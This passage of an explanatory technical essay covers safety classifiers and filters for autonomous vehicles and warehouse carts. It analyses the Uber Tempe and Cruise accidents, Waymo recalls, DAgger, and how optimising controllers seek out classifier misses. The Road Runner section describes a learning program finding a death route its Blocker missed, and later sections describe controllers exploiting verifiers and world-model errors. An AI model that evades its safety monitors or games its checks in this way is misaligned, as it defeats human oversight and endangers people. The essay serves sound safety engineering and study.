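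### Blind spots

The formula treats misses as independent, but a trained model often repeats the same mistake. If the carts' classifier mistakes an arm behind plastic film for more film, it will probably do so again. A blind spot is a kind of danger that the classifier misses every time, or nearly every time.

The table compares independent misses with one blind spot. In each row, the fleet meets 100 dangers a year and the average miss rate is 1%.

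| Pattern of misses | Chance of at least one miss in a year | Chance in ten years | Misses in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 63% | over 99.9% | usually 1 to 3 |
| Blind spot for arms behind film, which turn up at random and make up 1% of dangers | 63% | over 99.9% | usually 1 to 3 |
| The same blind spot, but one year in ten, at random, brings ten such arms and the other years none | 10% | 65% | 10 |

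A blind spot does not change P if its cases turn up at random, because each new danger still has a 1% chance of being one of them. If the cases come in clusters, P is lower, but a bad year brings ten misses. The operator will probably see no misses in the first year and may conclude that the classifier is better than it is. The ceiling of K × m still holds on average over many years, but the miss rate rises to 10% in the bad year.

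A blind spot also defeats repeated checks. Suppose a cart takes five images of every danger and brakes if the classifier raises an alarm on any of them. If the misses were independent, all five checks would fail once in 10 billion dangers. With the blind spot, they fail once in 100, because the arm looks like film in all five images. Separate safeguards can share a weakness in the same way.

### One model in a whole fleet

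Vehicles that run the same model share its blind spots. Waymo estimated in its construction-zone filing that all 3,871 recalled cars had the defect. If each car met a troublesome closure once in 20 years, the fleet would meet one about every two days.

The incidents also came in clusters. Of the 13 that NHTSA lists, five happened in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Independent errors would rarely cluster like this, but errors could easily do so when vehicles running identical software encounter the same roadworks. Some of the incidents may not have been classifier misses, because according to the filing the software also gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

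A shared model at least lets the operator correct every vehicle at once, and all of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. But AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then issued another recall and stopped driving on freeways, and that these incidents again caused no collisions or injuries.

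If the operator suspects that the classifier has a blind spot for a situation, they should count how often the whole fleet will meet that situation and assume that the classifier will miss it every time, instead of using the average miss rate.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors can also depend on each other because one mistake changes the situations the machine encounters next. For example, a cart that misjudges a stop may end up with its camera against a pallet. No careful driver would have recorded that view, so the model has no training data for it and is more likely to make another mistake.

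Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for models that learn to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Suppose the model chooses a wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the model's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to εT².

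The square comes from adding up the steps that remain after the first mistake. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε. In the worst case, the model never finds its way back, so a mistake at step 1 spoils T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This is about half of εT² and grows at the same rate. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, isolated mistakes would spoil an average of εT = 0.1 steps per run, while the bound εT² is 10 steps. If the first mistake spoils the rest of the run, the exact average is 4.9 steps.

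The share of runs that contain a mistake is the same in both cases, at most 10%. If the first mistake is itself the catastrophe, the risk is therefore at most εT, and the squared term is not needed. The squared term matters when the first mistake is harmless but leads to unfamiliar situations where a catastrophe becomes likely.

### How DAgger restores linear growth

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

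1. Record the expert at work and train a model on the recordings.
2. Let the model act, and have the expert label each situation it reaches with the right action.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new model on everything.
4. Repeat, and keep the model that does best in validation.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Training on more recordings of a human driver did not help, because the laps were all similar and the model did not learn from them how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off.

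Labels for situations the model itself gets into can improve it more than extra labels from the expert's runs. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot trained on labels from the expert's runs succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes with 26,373 labels and 78.8% with 111,555. With 26,373 labels collected using DAgger, it succeeded in 87.8%.

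The theory behind DAgger limits the extra cost to about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that a single model could achieve on the situations reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The cost grows linearly with T under these conditions:

- The expert can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, so u does not grow with T.
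- A model of the chosen type can achieve a low error on the situations that the learner reaches. Gao and colleagues point out that this is an assumption, not something that DAgger guarantees.
- The training method is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.
- There are enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT, and enough data in each.

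If the expert needs three steps to get the kart back on course, u is at most 3, and with the same ε and T as before the main term is 0.3. If a wrong action spoils all 100 steps whatever the expert does, u is 100 and the main term is 10 again. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible harm. The learner also has to make mistakes while the data is collected, so the carts should do this in a simulator or a lane with foam obstacles.

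### Later refinements of the bound

The εT² bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how much the model loses after training on n recorded runs. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the older analysis gives a loss of order T² × log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate models. They proved that plain imitation can reduce this to T × log|Π|/n without further help from the expert. This requires that the model use the same rule at every step, that one of the candidates match the expert exactly, and that training use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability.

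Real models may not match the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that if no candidate model does, the results of this kind of training again get worse as T grows. This may be one reason DAgger still helps so much in experiments.

For continuous actions, such as steering angles, error can grow far faster than quadratically. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can exceed its training error by a factor exponential in T. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away by themselves. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

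Sufficiently varied expert recordings can prevent the exponential growth, and their simulations also went better when the model planned several actions at a time and carried them out without looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that on 90 simulated robot tasks, choosing each action from a slightly older observation worked as well as planning several at once. Engineers can also round continuous actions to a fixed set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proved that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the rounded policy changes smoothly from one situation to the next. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert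 can avoid exponential growth in every case.

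## How wrong classifications led to harm in two road accidents

Whether a miss causes harm depends on the software that then predicts where things will move, decides whether to brake and chooses a fallback action, and on any person who is watching. The formula for a year's risk combines these factors in q, the probability that a miss ends in catastrophe. Investigators have traced these steps in detail for two accidents. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco in October 2023.

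### Changing labels in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental driving software was driving a Volvo at about 45 mph (20 m/s) in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account and lists every label the software gave her. Most of the distances below are estimates from the recorded speeds.

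| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 100 m | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 74 m | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 m | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 49 m | bicycle | standing still |
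| 2.5 | 47 m | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. An object's label affected its predicted path by determining its assumed goal. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no assumed goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

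The software also stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed. Suppose a walker is 8 m to the left of the car's path, 6.6 m a second later and 5.2 m a second after that. These positions give a speed of 1.4 m/s, so the walker will reach the car's path in a little under four seconds. If the label now changes, the software uses only the last position. It can't calculate a speed from one position, so it treats the walker as standing still 5.2 m away. In Tempe, the label changed so often that the software kept discarding the earlier positions that showed the woman was crossing.

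Keeping the history might not have been enough. The software kept the bicycle label from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, and during that time it predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane. Even the right label might have helped only partly, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it consistently labelled them as pedestrians and measured their movement.

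After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to include crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's simulation of the accident, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this accident, so the simulation is weaker evidence that the software would prevent a different one.

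Uber could probably have found the weakness in its own recordings. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators for this. Engineers can search recordings for the problem without labelling them by hand. They can count how often each tracked object's label changes, and compare the object's predicted position with its actual position a second or two later.

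Uber's earlier crashes were a much weaker warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

### How one second used up the stopping distance

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. From 44 mph, a stop within these limits takes about 41 m, compared with 28 m if full braking starts at once. The car was 41 m from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision. At that moment the predicted path still ran along the next lane, so the software did not brake.

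The software recognised the collision course 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid a collision within its limits. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such emergencies, a delay called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the software did not brake for the hazard or alert the operator.

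The vehicle travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 m during the wait. Another rule then let the software brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision altogether. It would not, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and planned a gentle slowdown.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of the effect of braking without the wait. The first two rows assume the brakes respond immediately, and the third uses the grip the police measured on the road.

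| Braking that starts 1.2 seconds before the impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| Within Uber's limits at the time | 35 mph |
| With braking that builds up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed | 23 mph |
| With all the available grip, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond | 14 mph |
| What happened, with the wait | 39 mph |

Removing the wait alone would have made little difference, because braking would still have built up too slowly. Without both restrictions, the car might have hit the woman at 14 mph, with about an eighth of the energy it had at 39 mph. By the end of the wait, even the hardest possible braking would have slowed the car by only about 4 mph.

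A car can also avoid a pedestrian without stopping if it slows enough for the person to walk clear. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

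Volvo's factory system switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, the companies solved both problems and kept the factory system on.

Uber had introduced the wait to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. This was a reasonable concern, because a sudden stop can cause a crash. Uber removed the wait after the accident and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where braking takes less than a third of the distance it takes at 45 mph, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

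Engineers could have discovered the danger of the wait before any road test by adding the distance the car travels in one second to its stopping distance. For the warehouse carts, a one-second wait at 4 m/s would add 4 m to a stopping distance of 2.8 m. Engineers can then use logs to measure how often the wait occurs, how much of the gap is left when it ends, and how often the hazard was real.

### The safety driver as the last safeguard

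Uber's design relied on an operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. Operators had to watch the road and keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman.

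The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to prevent complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to an automated system that usually works.

The software and the operator were meant to be separate safeguards, but a car that usually drives well gives its operator little reason to keep watching. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On this trip, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. A few months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car.

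Uber had warning signs too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it checked the cabin videos infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a problem. Uber could have reviewed a random sample of videos to estimate how often operators looked away, and used that figure in its risk calculation instead of assuming they were attentive. The company later put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

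### A harmful fallback in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and later moved forward, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m), according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

The software's classifications were correct before the impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical causes, found that the car had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan.

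The decisive misclassification came after the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the woman fell out of view of the lidar, the car's laser sensor, and that the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so instead of staying where it was, the car began pulling over to the kerb, moving at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

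Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a stopped car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it. But the safety of pulling over depends on classifying the collision correctly.

| Action after the collision | If nobody is under the car | If a person is under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | Blocks the lane, with some risk of another collision | Avoids dragging the person |
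| Pull over | Clears the lane | Drags the person |

Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car when the label is "side collision". Let D be the harm from dragging a person and B the harm from blocking the lane, including the risk of another collision. Pulling over reduces the expected harm only if

p × D < (1 − p) × B

When p is small, pulling over is justified only if p is less than about B/D. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, a person must be under the car in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 cases given that label. Blocking the lane is worse on a fast road, so B is larger and pulling over is easier to justify.

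Few classifiers could be shown to have such a low error rate just after a collision, because collisions are rare, which leaves little data about them, and a person on the ground close to the car may be outside the sensors' view. But the software had tracked the woman until the impact. A simple safeguard would be to assume that a person who disappears from the data right next to the car is still there, and to keep the car stationary until somebody has checked.

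Exponent found that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but had failed to identify this. If the software had located the car correctly, it might not have tried to pull over.

Cruise later recalled the software of 950 vehicles. In its recall summary, NHTSA quotes the company's explanation that the car could try to pull over when it should stay stopped, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

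Engineers can look for this kind of defect by deliberately giving the fallback software the wrong label. In simulation, they would pair every type of collision with every label the classifier can produce and check what the car does next. These pairs would have included a frontal collision labeled "side collision". A track test with a dummy lying in front of the car would show whether the sensors can detect a person there. For each pullover in the logs, engineers should compare the video with the collision label that triggered it, even if nobody was hurt.

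Companies need to take the same care when they report an accident. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting media reports that blamed the accident on their car instead of the Nissan. Staff played or tried to play the full video for regulators but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. An assessor who heard only about the first impact would have concluded that the Cruise car could hardly have done better.

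California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because the state's motor vehicle department said it had not heard about the dragging at the first meeting. Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars also moved when they should have stayed stopped for school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm because children may be crossing. In its December 2025 recall filing with NHTSA, which covered 3,067 vehicles, Waymo said that its cars stopped or slowed down for the bus, but sometimes drove on to clear the path because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

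The rule about not obstructing such vehicles predated the defect and became dangerous in August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Testing the new predictions alone could easily have missed the problem, because it appeared only when the software combined them with the old rule. Before each release, engineers can replay recorded encounters with school buses through the complete software and count how often the car sets off before the stop arm has folded in.

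Waymo found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The software rollout ended on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it said the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

Nobody has published a reliable rate of violations per encounter. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November 2025, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. By January, Education Week (2026) counted 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta. The Los Angeles district said it had no documented incidents, but a district can document only what a camera or a witness records.

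Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). That comparison is hard to judge without knowing how often human drivers met a stopped bus. At 3,000 encounters a week, a fleet that handled 99.9% of them correctly would still pass about three stopped buses a week.

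The software update did not end the violations. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin district wrote that five had occurred after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were under way. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. But CBS News reported in January that there had been at least four violations since the update. The district had asked Waymo not to drive while school buses were operating, which would have reduced dangerous encounters however well the software worked. A district spokesperson said the company refused.

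One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the bus and that no crash occurred.

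In this case the remote worker was the danger classifier and missed the danger. The fix described in the recall changed how the software reasoned about obstructing other vehicles, so it could not prevent this error. Waymo could measure how often its remote workers miss dangers by showing them recorded scenes with known answers. It could also require stronger evidence than a single "No" before a stopped car sets off again, because waiting needlessly behind a bus does very little harm.

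Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reported that investigators had added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to their inquiry. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the correction was adequate. The first Austin counts suggest that violations became less frequent after the correction, although the numbers are small. Most of the reported incidents came after the correction, but this doesn't prove that it had no effect, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it.

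Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Citations are a weak measure of success because police can issue them only for violations they learn about. Better evidence would be for Waymo to publish, from its own recordings, how many stopped school buses its cars had met since the correction and how many they had passed.

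## How a learning controller finds the dangers its classifier misses

A controller that searches for the best action can find its classifier's misses, even if nobody designed it to. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco encountered danger by chance. A planner, by contrast, compares many actions and picks the one that scores highest on its task, for example the one that delivers a package fastest. A controller trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, receives rewards for good results and gradually learns to favor the actions that earn the most. If a dangerous action scores well and the classifier labels it safe, either kind of controller will tend to choose it.

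### How a planner picks out the misses

Suppose a cart's planner compares 1,000 actions before each move. Ten of them are dangerous, and these ten also have the highest task scores, because a cart that brakes too late reaches the shelf sooner. The classifier has a miss rate of 10% and raises no false alarms, so on average it lets one of the ten through. The planner takes the highest-scoring action labelled safe, which will be a dangerous one if any got through. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is

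1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The same classifier's "safe" label is right about 99.9% of the time in a test on random actions, but only 35% of the time for the actions this planner carries out.

A longer search makes this worse. In the table, 1% of the actions are always dangerous and always score highest.

| Actions compared | Dangerous actions among them | Risk per decision, 10% miss rate | Risk per decision, 1% miss rate |
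|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

This result depends on dangerous actions tending to score higher than safe ones. If they scored no better, the risk would stay near 0.1%. Some link between danger and score is likely, though, because speed and short cuts usually earn points and leave less room to stop. If the ten dangerous actions look alike, the classifier may miss all of them or none, and the risk for a new situation falls to 10%. But if it does miss them, the planner will choose the same missed action every time the cart returns to that situation.

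The same effect occurs in language models when a verifier, a program or model that checks answers, selects one of several attempts. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered 20.9% of school mathematics questions correctly with one attempt per question. With 32 attempts and a perfect verifier, it answered 77.2% correctly. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when the experimenters flipped 10% of the verifier's verdicts, and to 28.7% when they flipped 30%.

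Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a system that submits a random accepted attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then a = τp is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. With N attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

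(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The result cannot exceed a/s, however large N becomes. With p = 20%, τ = 90% and f = 10%, this limit is 69%, and ten attempts already reach 66%. The misses matter less when N is small. Compared with a verifier that accepts no wrong answers, they lower the result by at most N × f, which is one percentage point for ten attempts and f = 0.1%.

If the system instead submits the attempt with the highest verifier score, the ceiling depends on how often the verifier is right about its top-scoring attempts. Its average accuracy over all accepted attempts is then a poor guide to the ceiling. For the same reason, the cart engineers should measure the miss rate separately for actions with high task scores, since the planner will pick those.

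Adding checkers helps less than one would hope because they can accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems each got past at least six of eight language-model judges. On three programming benchmarks, verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model had written them. For verifiers that give a score, this came from a badly calibrated threshold, so engineers should recheck the threshold whenever they upgrade the controller.

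According to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false pass. For example, a verifier might accept every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then about 1% if half of a model's attempts are right, but rises to about 91% if only one attempt in 1,000 is right. If a cart's planner has had dozens of proposals blocked before one gets through, that proposal deserves a second check.

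### The Road Runner experiment

In their Atari experiments of 2017, Saunders and colleagues watched a learning controller find a classifier's misses. They wanted to know whether a program could learn a game without causing a single catastrophe. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose an outcome in each game to stand for one:

- In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
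- In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the player must not lose a life on Level 1, which usually happens by touching the Coyote.

For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the program received a penalty each time. A classifier trained to imitate these decisions, the "Blocker", then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, at full speed. The team had set the Blocker's threshold to avoid misses, accepting some false alarms.

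Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by several other programs, so even one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone found no misses to exploit.

A flaw in Road Runner lets a player who dies at the right moment repeat part of Level 1 and score more points there than an unskilled player would on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for about 16 million frames. Then the program found another way of dying, in a part of the screen that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The Blocker did not recognise it, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

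The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The retrained Blocker still let through about 100 deaths per million frames, and a test that stopped after 15 million frames would have made the early version look reliable.

### Why penalties did not replace the Blocker

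Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large enough penalty for catastrophes makes blocking unnecessary. They had a person block catastrophes at first, then relied on penalties alone. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the program could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The programs caused far fewer catastrophes than they did without oversight, but the rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games.

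The researchers attributed this in Pong to forgetting. Once a program avoids a danger, it stops receiving examples of it, and further training can overwrite what it learned. They counted how often a trained Pong program still attempted a catastrophe with the Blocker in place:

| Attempted catastrophes per game | Program picks actions by their learned probabilities | Program always takes the most probable action |
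|---|---|---|
| Learning continues | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued. In the normal program, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the program had mastered the game. The problem persists in newer software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that, without a filter, learned to earn a reasonable reward in a simple grid world but committed safety violations throughout training.

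So the filter has to stay on after the controller seems to have learned. Keeping an ideal filter on does not reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary, a controller trained with it can converge to the best safe behaviour. Optimisation is harmless in that case because the filter has no misses for the controller to find. But *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for robots with many joints, notes that a learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so the paper's own proof does not cover the finished controller.

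### The cost of labelling rare dangers

A better Blocker needs more examples of danger, and somebody has to label them. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time this takes as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each dangerous one, and N is the number of dangerous examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

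0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s, or a little over four hours

ρ was low because the program, early in training, kept entering the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it mostly avoided the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of nonstop labelling, or about 330 eight-hour working days.

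The carts' dangers are just as rare, at one decision in 100,000. To find 120 of them in random records, people would have to label 12 million decisions, more than the fleet makes in a year. As the controller improves, they have to label even more decisions to find each new example. Engineers can lower ρ by collecting data early in training, while the controller still makes many mistakes in a simulator, or by searching for dangers deliberately. They can also reduce N with a classifier that learns from fewer examples. A human can hardly get t below 0.1 seconds, so reducing t cuts labeling time by a factor of eight at most.

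### How the controller changes its own cases

Even a controller that never searches for misses changes which cases the classifier has to judge. Suppose that when engineers tested the carts' classifier, one decision in 100,000 involved a narrow passage behind a rack. That is 100 of the fleet's 10 million decisions a year. The controller then learns that the passage saves ten seconds and uses it for one decision in 100, or 100,000 a year. If the classifier misses a danger in one of every 1,000 decisions there, the expected number of misses rises from 0.1 to 100 a year. The controller itself caused this distribution shift by improving at its task.

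The shift can also affect a filter that keeps learning. In the aircraft simulation from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller visited high-reward states more often, so the filter became more certain about them and they seemed safer than states with little data. By behaving slightly more riskily, the controller earned slightly more reward than one whose filter had perfect knowledge of the simulation.

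### Learned filters and critics since 2025

Researchers have since found the same kind of selection in critics, models that predict how much harm or reward will follow from an action. A harm critic's errors may average out to zero, but a controller that chooses the action with the lowest predicted harm tends to choose one whose harm is underestimated. Suppose ten actions each have a true harm of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. At least one estimate will be 8 in 99.9% of cases, so the controller will nearly always choose an action whose harm is underestimated by 2.

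Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* by comparing the critics' estimates in two established training methods with the average harm in 1,000 simulated runs. The estimates were consistently too low, so unsafe actions with high rewards looked safe. The team then stored the unsafe states that the controller had visited and raised the predicted harm of similar states. This brought the estimates close to the true values and reduced violations. Adding the same fixed amount to every estimate worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A violation meant exceeding an average harm limit, usually set at 25, so a controller could have accidents and still count as compliant.

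A filter's fallback policy can also favor dangerous actions that the filter misses. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained filters inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Such a simulator can be badly wrong where it has little data. In one example, a simulated car drove into a danger zone and the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. A fallback policy trained to choose whatever the world model rates safest will prefer actions that wrongly look safe because of errors like this.

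The researchers tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, 41% of the runs failed. An ordinary learned filter reduced this to 30%. A filter that also treated unfamiliar predictions as dangerous reduced it to 20%, but it intervened 38% of the time instead of 7%, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. The task controller had been trained without the filter, so these results don't include failures that a controller might learn to cause by training with it.

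Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, observed a controller learning to exploit its world model's errors, though their models evaluated task success, not danger. A simulated humanoid robot had to grasp a box and lift it. In the world model, the controller learned hand movements that made the box jump into the robot's grip or pulled it closer without touching it, neither of which works on a real robot. A danger classifier that relied on the same world model would be just as wrong about the consequences of these movements.

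*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that such errors are hard to rule out. If a controller can choose from a broad enough range of behaviours, any learned model whose ranking of them differs at all from the true one will reverse at least one pair. The proof excludes trivial cases in which all behaviours are equally good. The theorem does not show that training will find such a pair or that the error will be large. But *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that a powerful optimiser will find even tiny errors, and proposes training the simulator against an opponent that looks for them.

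### Retraining on the controller's own cases

The most direct remedy is to let the controller find the misses, then label them and retrain the classifier. This applies the idea behind DAgger to the classifier instead of the controller. Amigo and colleagues ran the controllers that had exploited their world model on the real humanoid, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the 16.5 hours they already had. The retrained model no longer showed the box jumping into the hand, and the final controller lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts.

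Each round removes the misses the controller has found, but the retrained classifier may have others. In the planner example, if every round halved the miss rate, the risk per decision would fall from 65% to 40%, then to 22% and 12%. It would take seven rounds to get below 1%, and dangerous examples would become rarer and harder to find each time.

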